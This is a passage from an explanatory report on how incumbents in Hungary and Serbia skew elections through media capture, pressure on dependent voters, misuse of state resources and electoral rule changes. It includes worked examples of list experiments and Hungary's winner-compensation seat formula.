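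Serbia's regulator was even less active than Hungary's. It had not taken a decision for 22 months, according to CRTA's *Campaigning without the paperwork* (2026), which covers March to early September. An inactive regulator can benefit the government because broadcasters face no penalty for breaking the rules on balance. CRTA also followed the sale of United Group's media, which included the critical channel N1, and the expansion of the state telecoms company, Telekom Serbia. Both affect what viewers can watch long after a campaign ends.

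The Student List won the election, as TISZA had won in Hungary that April, even though the incumbents in both countries controlled most of the media.

### What media monitoring measures and misses

Media monitors choose a sample of channels and record the same hours every day. For Serbia's 2023 election, ODIHR's *Media Monitoring Results* (2023) covered 21 November to 14 December. ODIHR's staff watched two public and four private national channels from 6 p.m. to midnight, and the main news programmes of three cable channels. They timed the coverage each party, politician and institution received and judged its tone. Monitors can also note the order of items, because a story that opens the bulletin reaches more people and seems more important than a later one.

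Time is the most reliable of these measures, since two people with stopwatches should get nearly the same result. Tone requires judgement, because a single report that a minister "opened a new hospital" sounds neutral, but thirty such reports in a month look like a campaign. Monitors therefore need written rules for classifying items, and can check for agreement by having several people classify the same broadcast.

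The monitoring dates are a bigger problem. ODIHR monitored Hungarian television for about five weeks, but the parties had been campaigning since mid-2025 and the government's allies had spent over a decade acquiring outlets. A channel could attack the opposition for months and then become fairer once foreign monitors arrived. Domestic groups can start much earlier. CRTA, for example, monitored the public broadcaster's coverage before the campaign.

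Monitoring also does little to explain why coverage is biased. Sales of outlets do not appear in a bulletin, and some important agreements are secret. In 2013, for example, Simicska obtained an option to buy TV2, which the public learned about only later. Recordings do not show self-censorship either. A journalist who expects the editor to reject a story about a minister's property may never suggest it, leaving no order to leak and no draft to compare with the broadcast.

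Omission is the hardest form of media bias to detect from a single outlet's coverage. After Serbia's 2026 election, the public broadcaster in the province of Vojvodina opened its early evening news by apologizing to viewers. It acknowledged years of silence on some matters and of one-sided, uncritical reporting, according to the Serbian site Nova srpska politička misao. Such admissions are rare, and this one came too late to inform voters.

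Researchers can estimate how much coverage is missing by comparing outlets, as Szeidl and Szucs did with Origo and Index. For example, two websites might each publish 100 articles a month about corruption until an ally of the government buys one of them. The purchased site then publishes 40 a month, while the other publishes 110 because there is more corruption to report. If the purchased site would otherwise have followed the same trend, 70 articles are missing each month. The method needs an independent outlet, so it becomes harder to use as capture spreads. It also fails if a story was hidden so well that neither outlet found it.

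Social media needs separate monitoring because users see different posts rather than one shared broadcast. In Hungary, ODIHR followed 99 political accounts on Facebook and Instagram and found AI-generated videos, but following public accounts does not show who saw each post.

### How observable media control is

Biased broadcasts are easy for outsiders to observe, since anyone can record them and check the monitors' work, but the decisions behind them are mostly private. For example, an observer can establish that M1 was hostile to TISZA without knowing who decided that it should be.

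Coverage is easiest to attribute to the government at a public broadcaster, where the government can influence management appointments. The owner of a private channel can say that its coverage reflects personal beliefs, and sometimes this is true. Company records can reveal an owner's ties to a minister. A sudden rise in state advertising after an outlet is sold is good evidence of a favour, but researchers needed years of commercial data to find this pattern in Hungary.

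Whether biased coverage breaks a clear rule also depends on who owns the outlet. Hungarian law required balance from public service media, so the observers could say that M1's coverage broke national law as well as international standards. But newspapers in established democracies openly support parties, and a businessman may lawfully buy one for that purpose. In December 2025, the European Commission began to test how far media rules can reach by opening proceedings against Hungary under the European Media Freedom Act. It cited state advertising, concentrated ownership and the regulator's lack of independence, among other problems. An observer who looked only at campaign coverage would have had trouble condemning these problems, because they are features of the whole media system.

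Monitors can measure bias reasonably well by comparing one channel with another in the same week, but they have no similar baseline for its effect on votes. Researchers could estimate an effect in Russia because access to NTV varied by region, but in most countries a captured national broadcaster reaches every region. The airtime figures for Hungary cannot show how many votes Fidesz gained from its coverage, or how much more heavily it would have lost without it.

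## Pressure on voters and use of state resources

An incumbent government can pressure people who depend on it for a wage or benefit by letting them know they could lose it if they vote against the government or stay at home. It can also campaign with administrative resources, meaning public money, staff, premises, data and powers. A mayor who hands out public jobs and lends the town's staff to a campaign is using both methods. The two leave different evidence because threats are usually made in private, while a government letter reaches thousands of homes.

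### From the party to the voter

A party cannot threaten millions of people itself, so it relies on brokers, who have a hold over voters and can deliver their support. A broker may be a mayor, a welfare official, an employer or a moneylender. The party has to persuade the broker to help, and the broker then has to persuade the voters.

Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, in *Political Machines at Work*, studied political campaigning in Russian workplaces during the 2011 parliamentary election. Campaigning at work takes up working time and may damage morale, so the government has to offer employers something in return, such as a contract, or threaten something worse, such as an inspection. It saves effort by choosing employers who need little inducement to cooperate. In a survey of company directors, political activity was more common in large firms, in firms that the state owned or bought from, and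 in industries such as mining, whose assets cannot be moved out of the state's reach. It was also more common in firms that gave workers benefits such as housing or health care, because those workers had more to lose.

A video secretly recorded shortly before the election shows the mayor of the Siberian city of Novokuznetsk asking the directors of the city's largest enterprises to encourage their workers to vote for United Russia. The mayor named no penalty for refusing, but told the directors to run the election properly "so it won't be painful or uncomfortable".

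In rural Hungary, the mayor often acts as the broker. After 2010, Orbán's government made most social assistance conditional on taking part in a public works scheme known as workfare, and gave municipalities wide discretion over who received help. ScienceBlog's *Study documents electoral corruption in Hungary* quotes the political scientist Isabela Mares as saying that the scheme is many people's only source of income in areas that have lost their industry. Mares and Lauren Young's research team saw one mayor bypass the formal procedure and interview applicants personally. Residents of another village said that their mayor protected an illegal moneylender, who in return pressed debtors to vote as the mayor wanted.

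Mayors have their own interests, so the central government cannot take their help for granted. Corvinus University's *Patronized agents* describes a model of when such an exchange can arise in Hungarian workfare, with the government, independent mayors and voters as separate players.

### Why a threat can work when the ballot is secret

In principle, a secret ballot lets a voter take a bribe or hear a threat and still vote for somebody else. Brokers can get around this by focusing on turnout, which they can see. In 2011, representatives of an energy company in the Russian republic of Mari El sat in a polling station and recorded which of the company's employees came. Review of Democracy's *The Dependence Paradox* (2026) describes a Hungarian village where, on election day in 2026, a local contractor sat in a car outside the polling station checking a list, probably of voters. After voting,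 some villagers drove to the sports field, where money changed hands.

A broker who can check only turnout does best to target people who favour the incumbent but might stay at home, since forcing the opposition's supporters to vote would gain nothing. This helps to explain why Mares and Young found that people in Hungary who felt close to a party were more likely to face threats than people who did not. Mayors tend to give workfare places to loyal supporters, who then have something to lose. Interviews in Hungary and Romania also suggested that brokers see such benefits as a reward for supporters and do not expect the benefits to change anyone's convictions.

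Some voters also doubt that their ballot is secret. Frye and colleagues report that after Russia's presidential election in March 2012, 33% of workers thought their employer might be able to find out how they had voted. Some employers gave them good reason to think so. The head doctor of a hospital in Bryansk asked employees to take absentee ballots and vote in the hospital's clinic.

Even a small doubt about the secrecy of the ballot can be enough to make a voter obey if she could lose a lot. In an invented example, a villager would pay €20 for the freedom to vote as she likes, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the mayor will discover a disloyal vote and take away a job worth €3,000 a year. Her expected loss from disobeying is 5% of €3,000, or €150, which is more than €20, so she obeys. A threat is also cheaper for the mayor than a bribe, because it costs nothing if the voter gives in.

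Research on Russia supports this reasoning. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi's *Hitting Them With Carrots* (2018) used survey experiments and citizens' reports of violations from the 2011–12 elections. Its evidence was consistent with the argument that intimidation is more likely where buying votes is expensive and employers have more power over their workers. Employers with less power seemed to add active monitoring, while a worker in a company town who could not find another job may obey without anyone checking.

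The other study, Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi's *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout in Russia*, asked 4,200 Russians in October 2014 how they would respond to different appeals to vote. Employers were more persuasive than party activists or local officials, and threats were more effective than other inducements. But the appeals were hypothetical, and people may not know how they would react to a real threat.

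Pressure can also lose an incumbent votes because it angers people, as Szakonyi's 2019 survey in Russia showed. In *Voter mobilization work*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi examined surveys from eight lower- and middle-income countries and found that pressure at work can raise turnout where officials have power over employers and employees. They also found that it can reduce support for the incumbent among other voters, who widely regard it as wrong. Incumbents therefore have a reason to keep threats private even when no foreign observers are present.

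### Measuring what people will not admit

People who fear for their jobs may not tell a stranger about it. Researchers therefore use list experiments, which estimate how common an experience is without asking anyone to admit to it.

Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two equal groups. They show the first group four ordinary items, such as receiving a leaflet or watching a debate, and ask how many apply. They show the second group the same four items plus a sensitive one, "somebody threatened my job because of the election". Respondents give only a number, so an interviewer who hears "three" cannot tell whether the threat is among them. Random assignment should make the groups alike in every other way, so if the first group averages 2.0 items and the second averages 2.2, the researchers would attribute the extra 0.2 to the sensitive item and estimate that 20% of people received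 such a threat.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because people's answers also vary with the ordinary items. If the counts in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 32%. If all 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be 2.5 points. The list also doesn't protect people to whom all five items apply, since answering "five" would reveal the threat.

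In December 2011, Frye and colleagues used a list experiment in a survey of 1,600 Russians. They asked how many things on a list would affect the respondent's job security, benefits or income in 2012. One group saw three items: job performance, the Russian economy and trade with China. The other group saw the same three plus a fourth, the respondent's decision to vote in the recent parliamentary election. The averages were 1.76 and 1.91, so about 15% of workers believed that voting or not voting would have consequences for them at work. The reported statistical test implies a range of roughly 3% to 27%.

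When asked directly in the same survey, a quarter of employed people said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted. The share was 37% among federal government employees and 22% among those in private firms. Only 11% said their employer had tried to influence which party they chose, which fits the argument that brokers concentrate on turnout. In the separate survey of directors, which covered 922 firms in 15 regional capitals, 24% reported some political activity at work. That figure includes directors who only distributed leaflets or gave a candidate a room for a meeting, so it is not an estimate of coercion.

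Mares and Young surveyed 1,860 people in 93 Hungarian villages and small towns shortly after the April 2014 parliamentary election. They chose the ordinary items to reduce the imprecision. One list included people voting at different times of day, people rushing to vote first thing in the morning, and the election commission being unable to give everyone a vote. The first two are common but seldom true together, and the third is rare, so most respondents answered "one". Because the ordinary answers vary so little, even a small difference between the groups is informative. In the example with 1,000 people, reducing the standard deviation of the ordinary answers from 1 to 0.4 would cut the margin of error from 12 points to about 6.

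Mares and Young's survey in Hungary included four sensitive items. About 7% of respondents had been offered a gift, drink or food for their vote, and about 5% expected a favour from the mayor's men if they voted the right way. The shares who feared that a relative would lose a workfare place, or that a moneylender would demand more, were between these two figures. Yet 96% of those who had voted believed that their ballot was secret. Mares and Young chose poor, competitive places in three counties where they expected to find such practices, so the percentages do not describe Hungary as a whole.

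Mares and Young's *Conditionality and coercion* compares Hungary with Romania and finds that mayors and local bureaucrats in both countries offered social benefits to voters who supported their candidates. List experiments in Romania and Bulgaria indicate that employers also intimidate workers. Such pressure on voters therefore does not depend on one party or on Hungary's workfare scheme, though the scheme gave mayors an unusually convenient way to apply it.

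The Russian and Hungarian surveys measured what people feared or expected, which can differ from what brokers did. Gossip may make a villager fear losing a workfare place even when no one has made a threat. That fear can still change a vote, but it is weak evidence against a particular mayor. The percentages also do not show how many votes the incumbent gained, since many people under pressure would have supported it anyway.

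### Pressure on voters in 2026

Before Hungary's election in April 2026, the International Election Observation Mission received "credible reports" that Roma and other vulnerable groups faced undue influence connected with public employment schemes, social services and vote buying. The wording of its statement implies that the observers believed what others had told them, not that they had seen threats themselves. The reports are more believable because they fit what Mares and Young had found 12 years earlier, but they do not show how many voters were affected.

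ODIHR's *Serbia early parliamentary elections 2023* reports that observers criticised pressure on public employees in that election. When ten mostly small Serbian municipalities held local elections in March 2026, Council of Europe observers passed on "allegations" from civil society groups and independent media about pressure on employees and voters. This is a weaker claim than "credible reports", because an observer can repeat an allegation without vouching for it.

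CRTA, a domestic observer group, counted more than 30 cases of pressure and attacks in its *Report on the Long Term Observation of the 2026 Local Elections* (2026), and noted pressure on workers in public and private jobs. CRTA's *Report on Election Day Observation Local Elections 2026* (2026) says that citizens and observers "reported recognising" employees of public institutions and companies from several cities among the people involved in incidents on election day. These reports link the incidents to the public sector but do not identify who sent the employees.

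Hundreds of Serbians also said they had been detained by police or had lost their jobs, allegedly for supporting the student movement, according to the Associated Press's *EU voices concern over reports of violence during Serbia elections, urges action* (2026). Even if only some of these accounts are true, they could make later threats more believable. Public employees who know a colleague who lost a job could feel threatened even without an explicit warning.

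By the parliamentary election in October, the pressure extended well beyond employees. ODIHR reported that voters, candidates and civil society faced intimidation and pressure. It made this finding without the qualification that observers had used in Hungary, but did not explain the basis for it in its summary. CRTA reported that a verbal or physical incident connected with people's political activity occurred almost every other day from May to September. It also reported that independent experts had confirmed Pegasus spyware infections on the phones of at least 14 members of the student movement and an opposition party. Forensic evidence from a phone is much stronger than an account of a conversation, but it may not identify who ordered the surveillance.

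### State resources and personal data

The use of state resources in campaigns is much easier to document than threats. In Hungary, the International Election Observation Mission reported misuse of public office and the resources of state-owned companies, and gave names and dates. On 26 February, the justice minister, a Fidesz candidate, handed out gift packages for newborn babies at a public event. In early March, 43 mayors signed a letter urging people to support a Fidesz candidate. Orbán wrote to voters on official letterhead about the war in Ukraine, and his letters repeated his party's campaign messages. Billboards for the state energy company MVM carried the words "Energy. Security".

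Parties other than Fidesz also benefited from public resources. Observers found campaign messages from across the political spectrum in municipal magazines, some of which used public money. Opposition parties that run a town can exploit the town's resources, but they cannot match a national government that controls ministries and state companies.

During the campaign, the government also used personal details that people had given when registering for government programmes to send them messages on security that largely echoed Fidesz's. An opposition party has to collect contacts one by one, while a government can reach people who never agreed to hear from a party. By 9 April, the data protection authority had received 34 complaints about campaign messages from government bodies since the start of the election period. The number of complaints is probably a poor guide to how many people received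 such messages, because few recipients would know where their details had come from or bother to complain.

Some misuse of data in Hungary was unrelated to the government. People complained that candidates had forged signatures or used voters' details without permission to get onto the ballot. Reports made on an official checking website involved at least 90 candidates from ten organisations.

Political Capital points out that publicly funded messages helped the governing side campaign continuously and avoid safeguards that apply to political actors. An advertisement paid for by a ministry does not have to be counted as party campaigning, even if it uses the party's slogan.

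In Serbia, CRTA recorded more than 1,200 activities by senior state officials from May to August 2026 and judged that 18% of them involved some misuse of public resources or office. The rest may have been ordinary government work. Officials opened facilities, promoted health campaigns and visited households, sometimes with banners and T-shirts bearing the name of the ruling party's planned candidate list. CRTA also found that one in seven of the ruling party's own activities involved material benefits for voters, such as parcels or household appliances.

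The pension fund and the post office distributed a letter from President Vučić to pensioners and people on social benefits. According to CRTA, recipients gave their telephone numbers and signatures, but nobody clearly told them why or how long the information would be kept. A party could later use such details to contact supporters or check who had voted, but CRTA did not establish that anyone did so.

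### Separating governing from campaigning

Governments still have to pay pensions, open hospitals and announce policies before an election, and voters are entitled to reward them for it. Cross-national research finds that governments often spend more before elections, but the increase alone does not make the spending an abuse. Observers therefore need a way to distinguish governing from campaigning.

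The guidelines of ODIHR and the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts at the Council of Europe, state that during campaigns there should be "no major announcements linked to or aimed at creating a favourable perception" of a party or candidate. This rule is hard to apply because nearly every popular announcement creates a favourable perception of the government, and observers cannot see what ministers intended.

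Observers can ask more concrete questions, such as whether the government planned the measure before the election became likely, whether it takes similar measures in other years, whether recipients qualify under a general rule or an official chooses them, and whether the publicity uses a party's name or slogans. The table applies these questions to several cases from 2026.

| Case | Sign of ordinary governing | Sign of campaigning |
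|---|---|---|
| Hungary: extra monthly pensions | Pensioners qualify whatever their politics | The government introduced a 14th monthly pension and publicised it in February |
| Hungary: Orbán's letters | A war next door is a legitimate government concern | The letters repeated Fidesz's campaign messages |
| Hungary: MVM's billboards | Supplying energy is the company's business | The theme matched the ruling party's campaign |
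| Serbia: one-off payments | People may need the money | The packages were far larger than those before earlier elections |
| Serbia: health campaigns and household visits | Officials can properly promote public health | Some carried the name of a candidate list |

Party slogans on a state activity such as public health work are the clearest sign of campaigning, because the work does not require them. It is harder to judge whether spending is campaigning. Serbia's government announced almost €1 billion in cash payments through two measures, twice as much as each of the comparable packages before the 2022 and 2023 campaigns. The size and timing suggest an electoral motive, but the government could answer that prices had risen and households needed help.

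General spending can win votes without any threat or private bargain. By one estimate, eligibility for rural subsidies raised Fidesz's vote by at least 1.7 percentage points in eligible villages, mainly by bringing out its supporters and discouraging the opposition's voters. If everyone in an eligible village can apply under the same rules, the subsidy may be ordinary policy, even if it is well targeted. It becomes coercion if a mayor threatens to take it away from people who vote the wrong way.

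A ban on new spending during the official campaign would be easy to enforce, but a government could avoid it by announcing the payments before it calls the election. In 2026, Serbia's ruling majority kept others uncertain for months about whether and when there would be an early election, so it alone could plan its announcements around the date. A much longer ban would limit this advantage but could stop a government from responding to a recession or a flood.

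### How pressure and state resources fare on the four tests

Outsiders usually cannot witness pressure on voters through jobs and benefits. A supervisor can make a threat in a few words at work, and a voter who already understands the risk may not need to be threatened. Observers can sometimes see a broker checking names outside a polling station, but the list might be a party's ordinary record of its supporters. Campaigning with state resources, by contrast, leaves letters, billboards and videos that anyone can examine.

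Threats are also hard to attribute to the incumbent. A mayor or an employer may act on orders, out of personal loyalty or in the hope of winning a contract, and recordings like the one from Novokuznetsk are rare. An official letterhead or a minister's presence makes the use of state resources much easier to trace, although a state company can claim that it designed its own advertisements.

Threatening voters breaks a clearer rule than misusing state resources does. Threats plainly violate the standard of a free choice, so an observer who can prove them can easily condemn them. Hungarian law did not explicitly prohibit the misuse of public office and administrative resources for campaigning, so observers had to rely on international commitments, such as the one OSCE states made in 1990 to keep the state separate from political parties. Serbia had more rules to enforce, but when CRTA reported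 in September, it did not know the outcome of any of its seven complaints to the country's anti-corruption agency.

Researchers lack a good baseline for measuring how pressure on voters or the use of state resources changes votes. A list experiment can estimate how many people felt pressure, but not how they would have voted without it. Researchers can compare places that qualify for a subsidy with similar places that do not, but when a letter goes to the whole country, there is no comparison group.

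## Rewriting electoral rules to favour the incumbent

A change in electoral law lasts until somebody repeals it, while an incumbent has to renew threats, favours and friendly coverage at every election. A party that controls parliament can make such a change openly and legally. One change may give it only a few extra seats, but several together can decide who governs, or whether the winner can rewrite the constitution alone.

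### Stealth authoritarianism and autocratic legalism

In *Stealth Authoritarianism*, Varol (2015) applies the title phrase to governments that use the legal tools of respected democracies for anti-democratic ends, by which Varol means making the incumbent so hard to unseat that power may not change hands even after voters have changed their minds. Like Hyde, Varol thinks rulers adapted to foreign pressure after the Cold War, in this case by using the kinds of laws that democracies also have. Varol adds that foreign promoters of democracy unintentionally helped them by relying on standard checklists, which make it easier to spot a closed newspaper than a small change in how parliamentary seats are allocated.

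Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak changed the rules for presidential elections in 2005, under American pressure to liberalise. Parties could now nominate candidates, but only if they were five years old and held 5% of the seats in each chamber of parliament. Only Mubarak's own party qualified. A waiver let other parties take part in the first election. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice praised the new system as a step toward full democracy.

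The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a similar pattern "autocratic legalism", a term the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* traces to Javier Corrales's work on Venezuela. An autocratic legalist wins an election and uses that mandate to remove the limits on executive power by lawful means. In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Scheppele argues that each new rule may have a respectable precedent even though the combination has none. American politicians gerrymander, but their districts must be nearly equal in size and each state draws its own map. Germany has let district sizes vary by up to 15% above or below the average, but it allocates list seats so that each party's total matches its national vote. A government that copies the gerrymandering and the uneven districts without either safeguard can win far more seats than its votes justify, and can defend each rule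 by naming a democracy that has it.

Varol and Scheppele both argue from cases, and Scheppele's main case, Hungary, is poor evidence that observers cause the shift to legal methods. Hungarians had voted out most of their governments since 1990, so Hungary had no established practice of falsifying results for observers to displace. Fidesz rewrote the electoral law after winning two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, and it may have chosen legal methods simply because that majority made them possible.

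### Telling manipulation from reform

Almost every change in electoral rules helps someone, and so does keeping the old rules. Even a large advantage does not prove that a rule was designed for the party that benefits. Turkey introduced a 10% threshold for entering parliament in the early 1980s, after two decades of weak coalitions. In 2002, nearly half of all votes went to parties that fell short of it, and the Justice and Development Party won 64% of the seats with 34% of the vote. That party was a year old and had played no part in writing the rule. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the threshold in 2008.

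Critics of rule changes reply that even if outsiders cannot know a government's motives, they can judge how it made a change by looking at the timing, who drafted the rule, and whether opponents and the public had a real chance to influence it. The Venice Commission's code of good practice advises against changing the basic elements of electoral law in the year before a vote. It also says that whoever redraws districts should consider the opinion of a committee with a majority of independent members. These tests are useful but imperfect, since a government can draw a fair map in secret or hold months of hearings and still draw an unfair one.

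The remaining test is whether the changes, taken together, favour the government. If each of six changes were equally likely to help either side, the chance that all six would help the government would be 1 in 64, so a long run in its favour is suspicious. This is only a rough guide, because the changes may be connected and critics tend to list those that helped the government. A fair test also has to include changes that made no difference or helped the opposition.

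### Hungary's electoral system

Voters choose 106 of the 199 members of Hungary's parliament in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and 93 from national party lists. Before Fidesz changed the system, it already gave the largest party a larger share of seats than of votes. In 1994 the Socialists won 54% of the seats with 33% of the vote, and in 2010 Fidesz won 68% with 53%, according to Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022).

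Fidesz put the new rules into "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can amend. Pablo Hispán, who led the Council of Europe parliamentarians observing the 2026 election, notes in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (2026) that such requirements should normally encourage consensus. In Hungary, they let one party set the rules alone and made it hard for a later majority to reverse them.

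Under Hungary's old law, a district held a run-off if nobody won more than half the vote, which gave opposition voters a chance to unite behind one candidate. Fidesz abolished the run-off. This suited a large party facing a divided opposition, though Britain also elects its parliament in a single round. In 2014, Fidesz won 91% of the districts with 45% of the vote.

Hungary's government drew the first new district map behind closed doors in 2011. Districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, and the larger ones were in areas where the left was strong, so a vote there counted for less. One study found that Fidesz would have won ten more seats than the left under this map if each had received the same number of votes.

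In 2024, Hungary's parliament redrew more than a third of the districts. Budapest went from 18 seats to 16, and the surrounding Pest county from 12 to 14. Hungarian Conservative's *Key Reforms to Hungary's Election System Passed by Parliament* reports a vote of 134 to 52. The official reason was to give all citizens equal influence, and the population had shifted. The opposition pointed out that the governing parties were weaker in Budapest and stronger in Pest. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on act LXXIX of 2024 amending certain laws relating to elections* found that both the procedure and the new boundaries "suggest possible political motivations".

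The new map made districts slightly more equal in size. In 2022, 25 districts differed from the average size by more than 10%, the usual international limit, and the largest deviation was 33%. In 2026, 20 districts still exceeded that limit, and the largest deviation was 22%. The same map could both correct the sizes and help Fidesz, so the need for a new map does not show why parliament chose this one.

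In Hungary, a party that wants a national list must run candidates in at least 71 of the 106 districts, spread over at least 14 counties and the capital. Until 2020 it needed candidates in only 27. Each candidate needs 500 valid signatures, so a new party must collect at least 35,500.

The rule also forces opposition parties that want their own lists to run against each other in many districts, which splits the vote. Parties can avoid this by sharing a list, but they then face a threshold of 10% of the vote for two parties and 15% for three or more, instead of 5%. Six parties shared a list in 2022 and lost badly. In 2026, several parties didn't put up lists, in order to help TISZA, and only five lists were on the ballot, the fewest since 1990.

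The government raised the requirement after two elections had shown that the opposition could win only by uniting, which makes the timing suspicious. A government could defend the requirement as a way to keep out sham parties, since at least 250 new parties appeared for the 2018 election, some with names very like those of real opposition parties. But Scheppele writes that Fidesz had encouraged new parties by making them easier to found and offering them public money.

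Parliament elects seven members of the National Election Commission to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and each party with a parliamentary group appoints one delegate. In 2026 the seven elected members and the delegates of Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democrats, held nine of the 15 votes. The International Election Observation Mission found that these nine members regularly voted as a bloc and that the commission's rulings on the merits of complaints largely favoured the ruling party. Only the commission's president could propose decisions.

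A 2022 amendment took the vote away from delegates of parties without a parliamentary group. TISZA was too new to have one, so its delegate could speak but not vote. In the same year, parliament followed an ODIHR recommendation and let the delegates of parliamentary parties serve for the whole term, which was an improvement but did not help TISZA.

In June 2025, ten months before the election, Hungary's parliament removed the limits on campaign spending. Germany has no such limits either. The change may have mattered less than it seems, because Fidesz spent ten times as much on political advertising as the whole opposition in 2022, when the limits still applied.

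Parliament had also increased the funding of its party groups, which they may use for campaigns. In 2024 the groups received 6.8 billion forints (about €18 million), 68% of which went to Fidesz. The seemingly neutral rule of funding groups by size gave the governing coalition extra money for the next campaign, because the electoral system had given it 68% of the seats for 54% of the vote. TISZA got nothing from this fund, though it qualified for the separate campaign subsidy paid to every registered list.

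**Voters abroad.** Nearly 500,000 citizens without a Hungarian address, most of them in Romania and Serbia, could vote by post in 2026, but only for a party list. Hungarians who had moved abroad but kept an address at home could vote for both a party list and a constituency candidate, but had to travel to an embassy or consulate. In 2022, Fidesz won 94% of the postal votes, which Scheppele estimates were worth 2.5 seats. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted the difference in treatment as reasonable.

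### A worked example of winner compensation

Many mixed electoral systems compensate losers by adding a defeated district candidate's votes to the total for their party's list. Before the 2014 election, Fidesz added compensation for winners. If a candidate wins a district by 400 votes to 200, they needed only 201 votes to win, so the other 199 now also go to their party's list.

Suppose a country has 100 districts with 1,000 voters each, and another 100 seats filled from party lists. Party A wins 80 districts by 600 votes to 400, and party B wins the other 20 by the same margin. Each voter chooses the same party in both votes, so A has 56,000 list votes and B has 44,000.

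B's candidates lost in 80 districts with 400 votes each, which adds 32,000 votes to B's list. A's candidates lost in 20 districts, which adds 8,000 to A's. Under winner compensation, each victory adds another 199 votes, for a total of 15,920 for A and 3,980 for B. The table shows how these votes change the result if the list seats are proportional to the totals.

| Votes added to the lists | A's total | B's total | List seats, A–B | A's share of all 200 seats |
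|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56,000 | 44,000 | 56–44 | 68% |
| Losers' votes | 64,000 | 76,000 | 46–54 | 63% |
| Losers' votes and winners' surplus | 79,920 | 79,980 | 50–50 | 65% |

Loser compensation takes ten seats from A, and winner compensation gives four of them back. Most of A's advantage comes from the districts, where it won 80% of the seats with 56% of the vote. Winner compensation weakens the correction for that advantage, especially for a party that wins by wide margins. If A had won its districts by 510 votes to 490, each victory would have added only 19 votes.

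Scheppele calculates that winner compensation gave Fidesz six seats in 2014, five in 2018 and six in 2022. Fidesz won 133, 133 and 135 seats in those elections, and a two-thirds majority requires 133. Without the rule, it would have won 127, 128 and 129, enough to govern comfortably but not to change the constitution alone.

### Votes and seats in 2022 and 2026

The compensation formula does not refer to the government. In 2026 the opposition party TISZA won the most votes and benefited from the system even more than Fidesz had. The table uses Scheppele's figures for 2022 and those in Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). The proportional figures show how many seats the winner would have received if all parties above the threshold had shared the 199 seats in proportion to their list votes.

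| | Fidesz, 2022 | TISZA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's list vote | 54% | 53.2% |
| Winner's seats | 135 (68%) | 141 (71%) |
| Winner's seats if proportional | about 114 | about 109 |
| Runner-up's list vote | 34% | 38.6% |
| Runner-up's seats | 57 (29%) | 52 (26%) |

TISZA won a slightly smaller share of the vote than Fidesz did in 2022 and faced a stronger opponent, yet it won six more seats. It won about 32 more seats than a proportional result would have given it, compared with 21 more for Fidesz. It won 96 of the 106 districts. Political Capital calculated that TISZA would have won two-thirds of the seats even without winner compensation, according to Daily News Hungary.

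In *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), Scheppele describes a tipping point in Hungary's electoral system, at which a party that wins enough of the countryside gets a much larger share of seats than of votes. A government that expects to remain the largest party can therefore give itself an advantage through a rule that applies equally to everyone, but the same rule will magnify its defeat if it loses.

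An electoral system is biased toward a party if that party would win more seats than its rival with the same number of votes. This differs from a bonus for the largest party, whichever party that is. Hungary's uneven districts could create such a bias. Before the election, *Wybory na Węgrzech* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, estimated that TISZA would need a lead of about 17 percentage points to win two-thirds of the seats, and Fidesz only about 13. TISZA won two-thirds of the seats with a lead of 14.6 points and had eight seats to spare. The estimate may have been too high, or it may have left out postal votes, which have usually favoured Fidesz. Either way, a remaining bias could have cost TISZA some seats without changing who won, but in a close election it could determine which party governs.

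### Changing who may stay in office

Some incumbents change the rules on how long they may stay in office. In July 2025, El Salvador's legislature, filled with President Nayib Bukele's loyalists, abolished presidential term limits and lengthened each term from five years to six. In October, Djibouti's parliament removed the age limit for presidential candidates so that Ismaïl Omar Guelleh, president since 1999, could run for a sixth term. Both cases come from Grothe and Vaughan's *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a 2026 report for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom.

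These changes let a ruling party keep its best-known candidate, who already controls the government's staff and money, instead of having to find a new one. Longer terms also give voters fewer chances to remove a president. Such changes can accumulate. Uganda's parliament repealed the two-term limit in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, each time removing an obstacle to another term for Yoweri Museveni, who has been president since 1986.

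Grothe and Vaughan count at least 36 countries whose current leaders have changed these rules or benefited from a change. The count shows how common the practice is, but it doesn't show that the practice is spreading, because some of the changes were made nearly 20 years ago or earlier. More than 85% of the presidents seeking to prolong their rule are in countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free", where an election might not have removed them even without a rule change.

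Defenders of changes to term limits can argue that voters should be free to keep a leader they like. Prime ministers seldom face term limits, and Orbán governed Hungary for 16 years in a row without having to change one. Grothe and Vaughan answer that a parliament can dismiss a prime minister who loses its confidence. That safeguard was weak in Hungary, where, according to Scheppele, Orbán personally approved every Fidesz candidate for parliament.

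Removing a term limit is easier to resist than adjusting a seat formula, because everyone knows whom it will help. In Indonesia, powerful figures in the ruling coalition stopped President Joko Widodo from seeking a third term in 2024. In Burundi, protests broke out in 2015 when Pierre Nkurunziza ran for a third term, and security forces killed dozens of people. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008 and avoided openly breaching it by becoming prime minister. He returned to the presidency four years later.

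### Why observers meet the rules as settled facts

When ODIHR began monitoring Hungarian television in March 2026, the spending limits had been gone for nine months and the new district map was more than a year old. Winner compensation had already applied in three elections. Parties had chosen their candidates and alliances to suit these rules, and changing the rules that late would itself have been unfair. In 2025, PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, called for Hungary to completely overhaul its electoral law, but to do so only after the 2026 election.

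Observers who arrive a few weeks before a vote mostly see officials applying the law. In Hungary, the election commission cancelled the list of a small coalition that had failed to find the 71 candidates required under a rule parliament adopted in 2020. Officials had followed the rule correctly, so any objection had to be to parliament's decision to adopt it.

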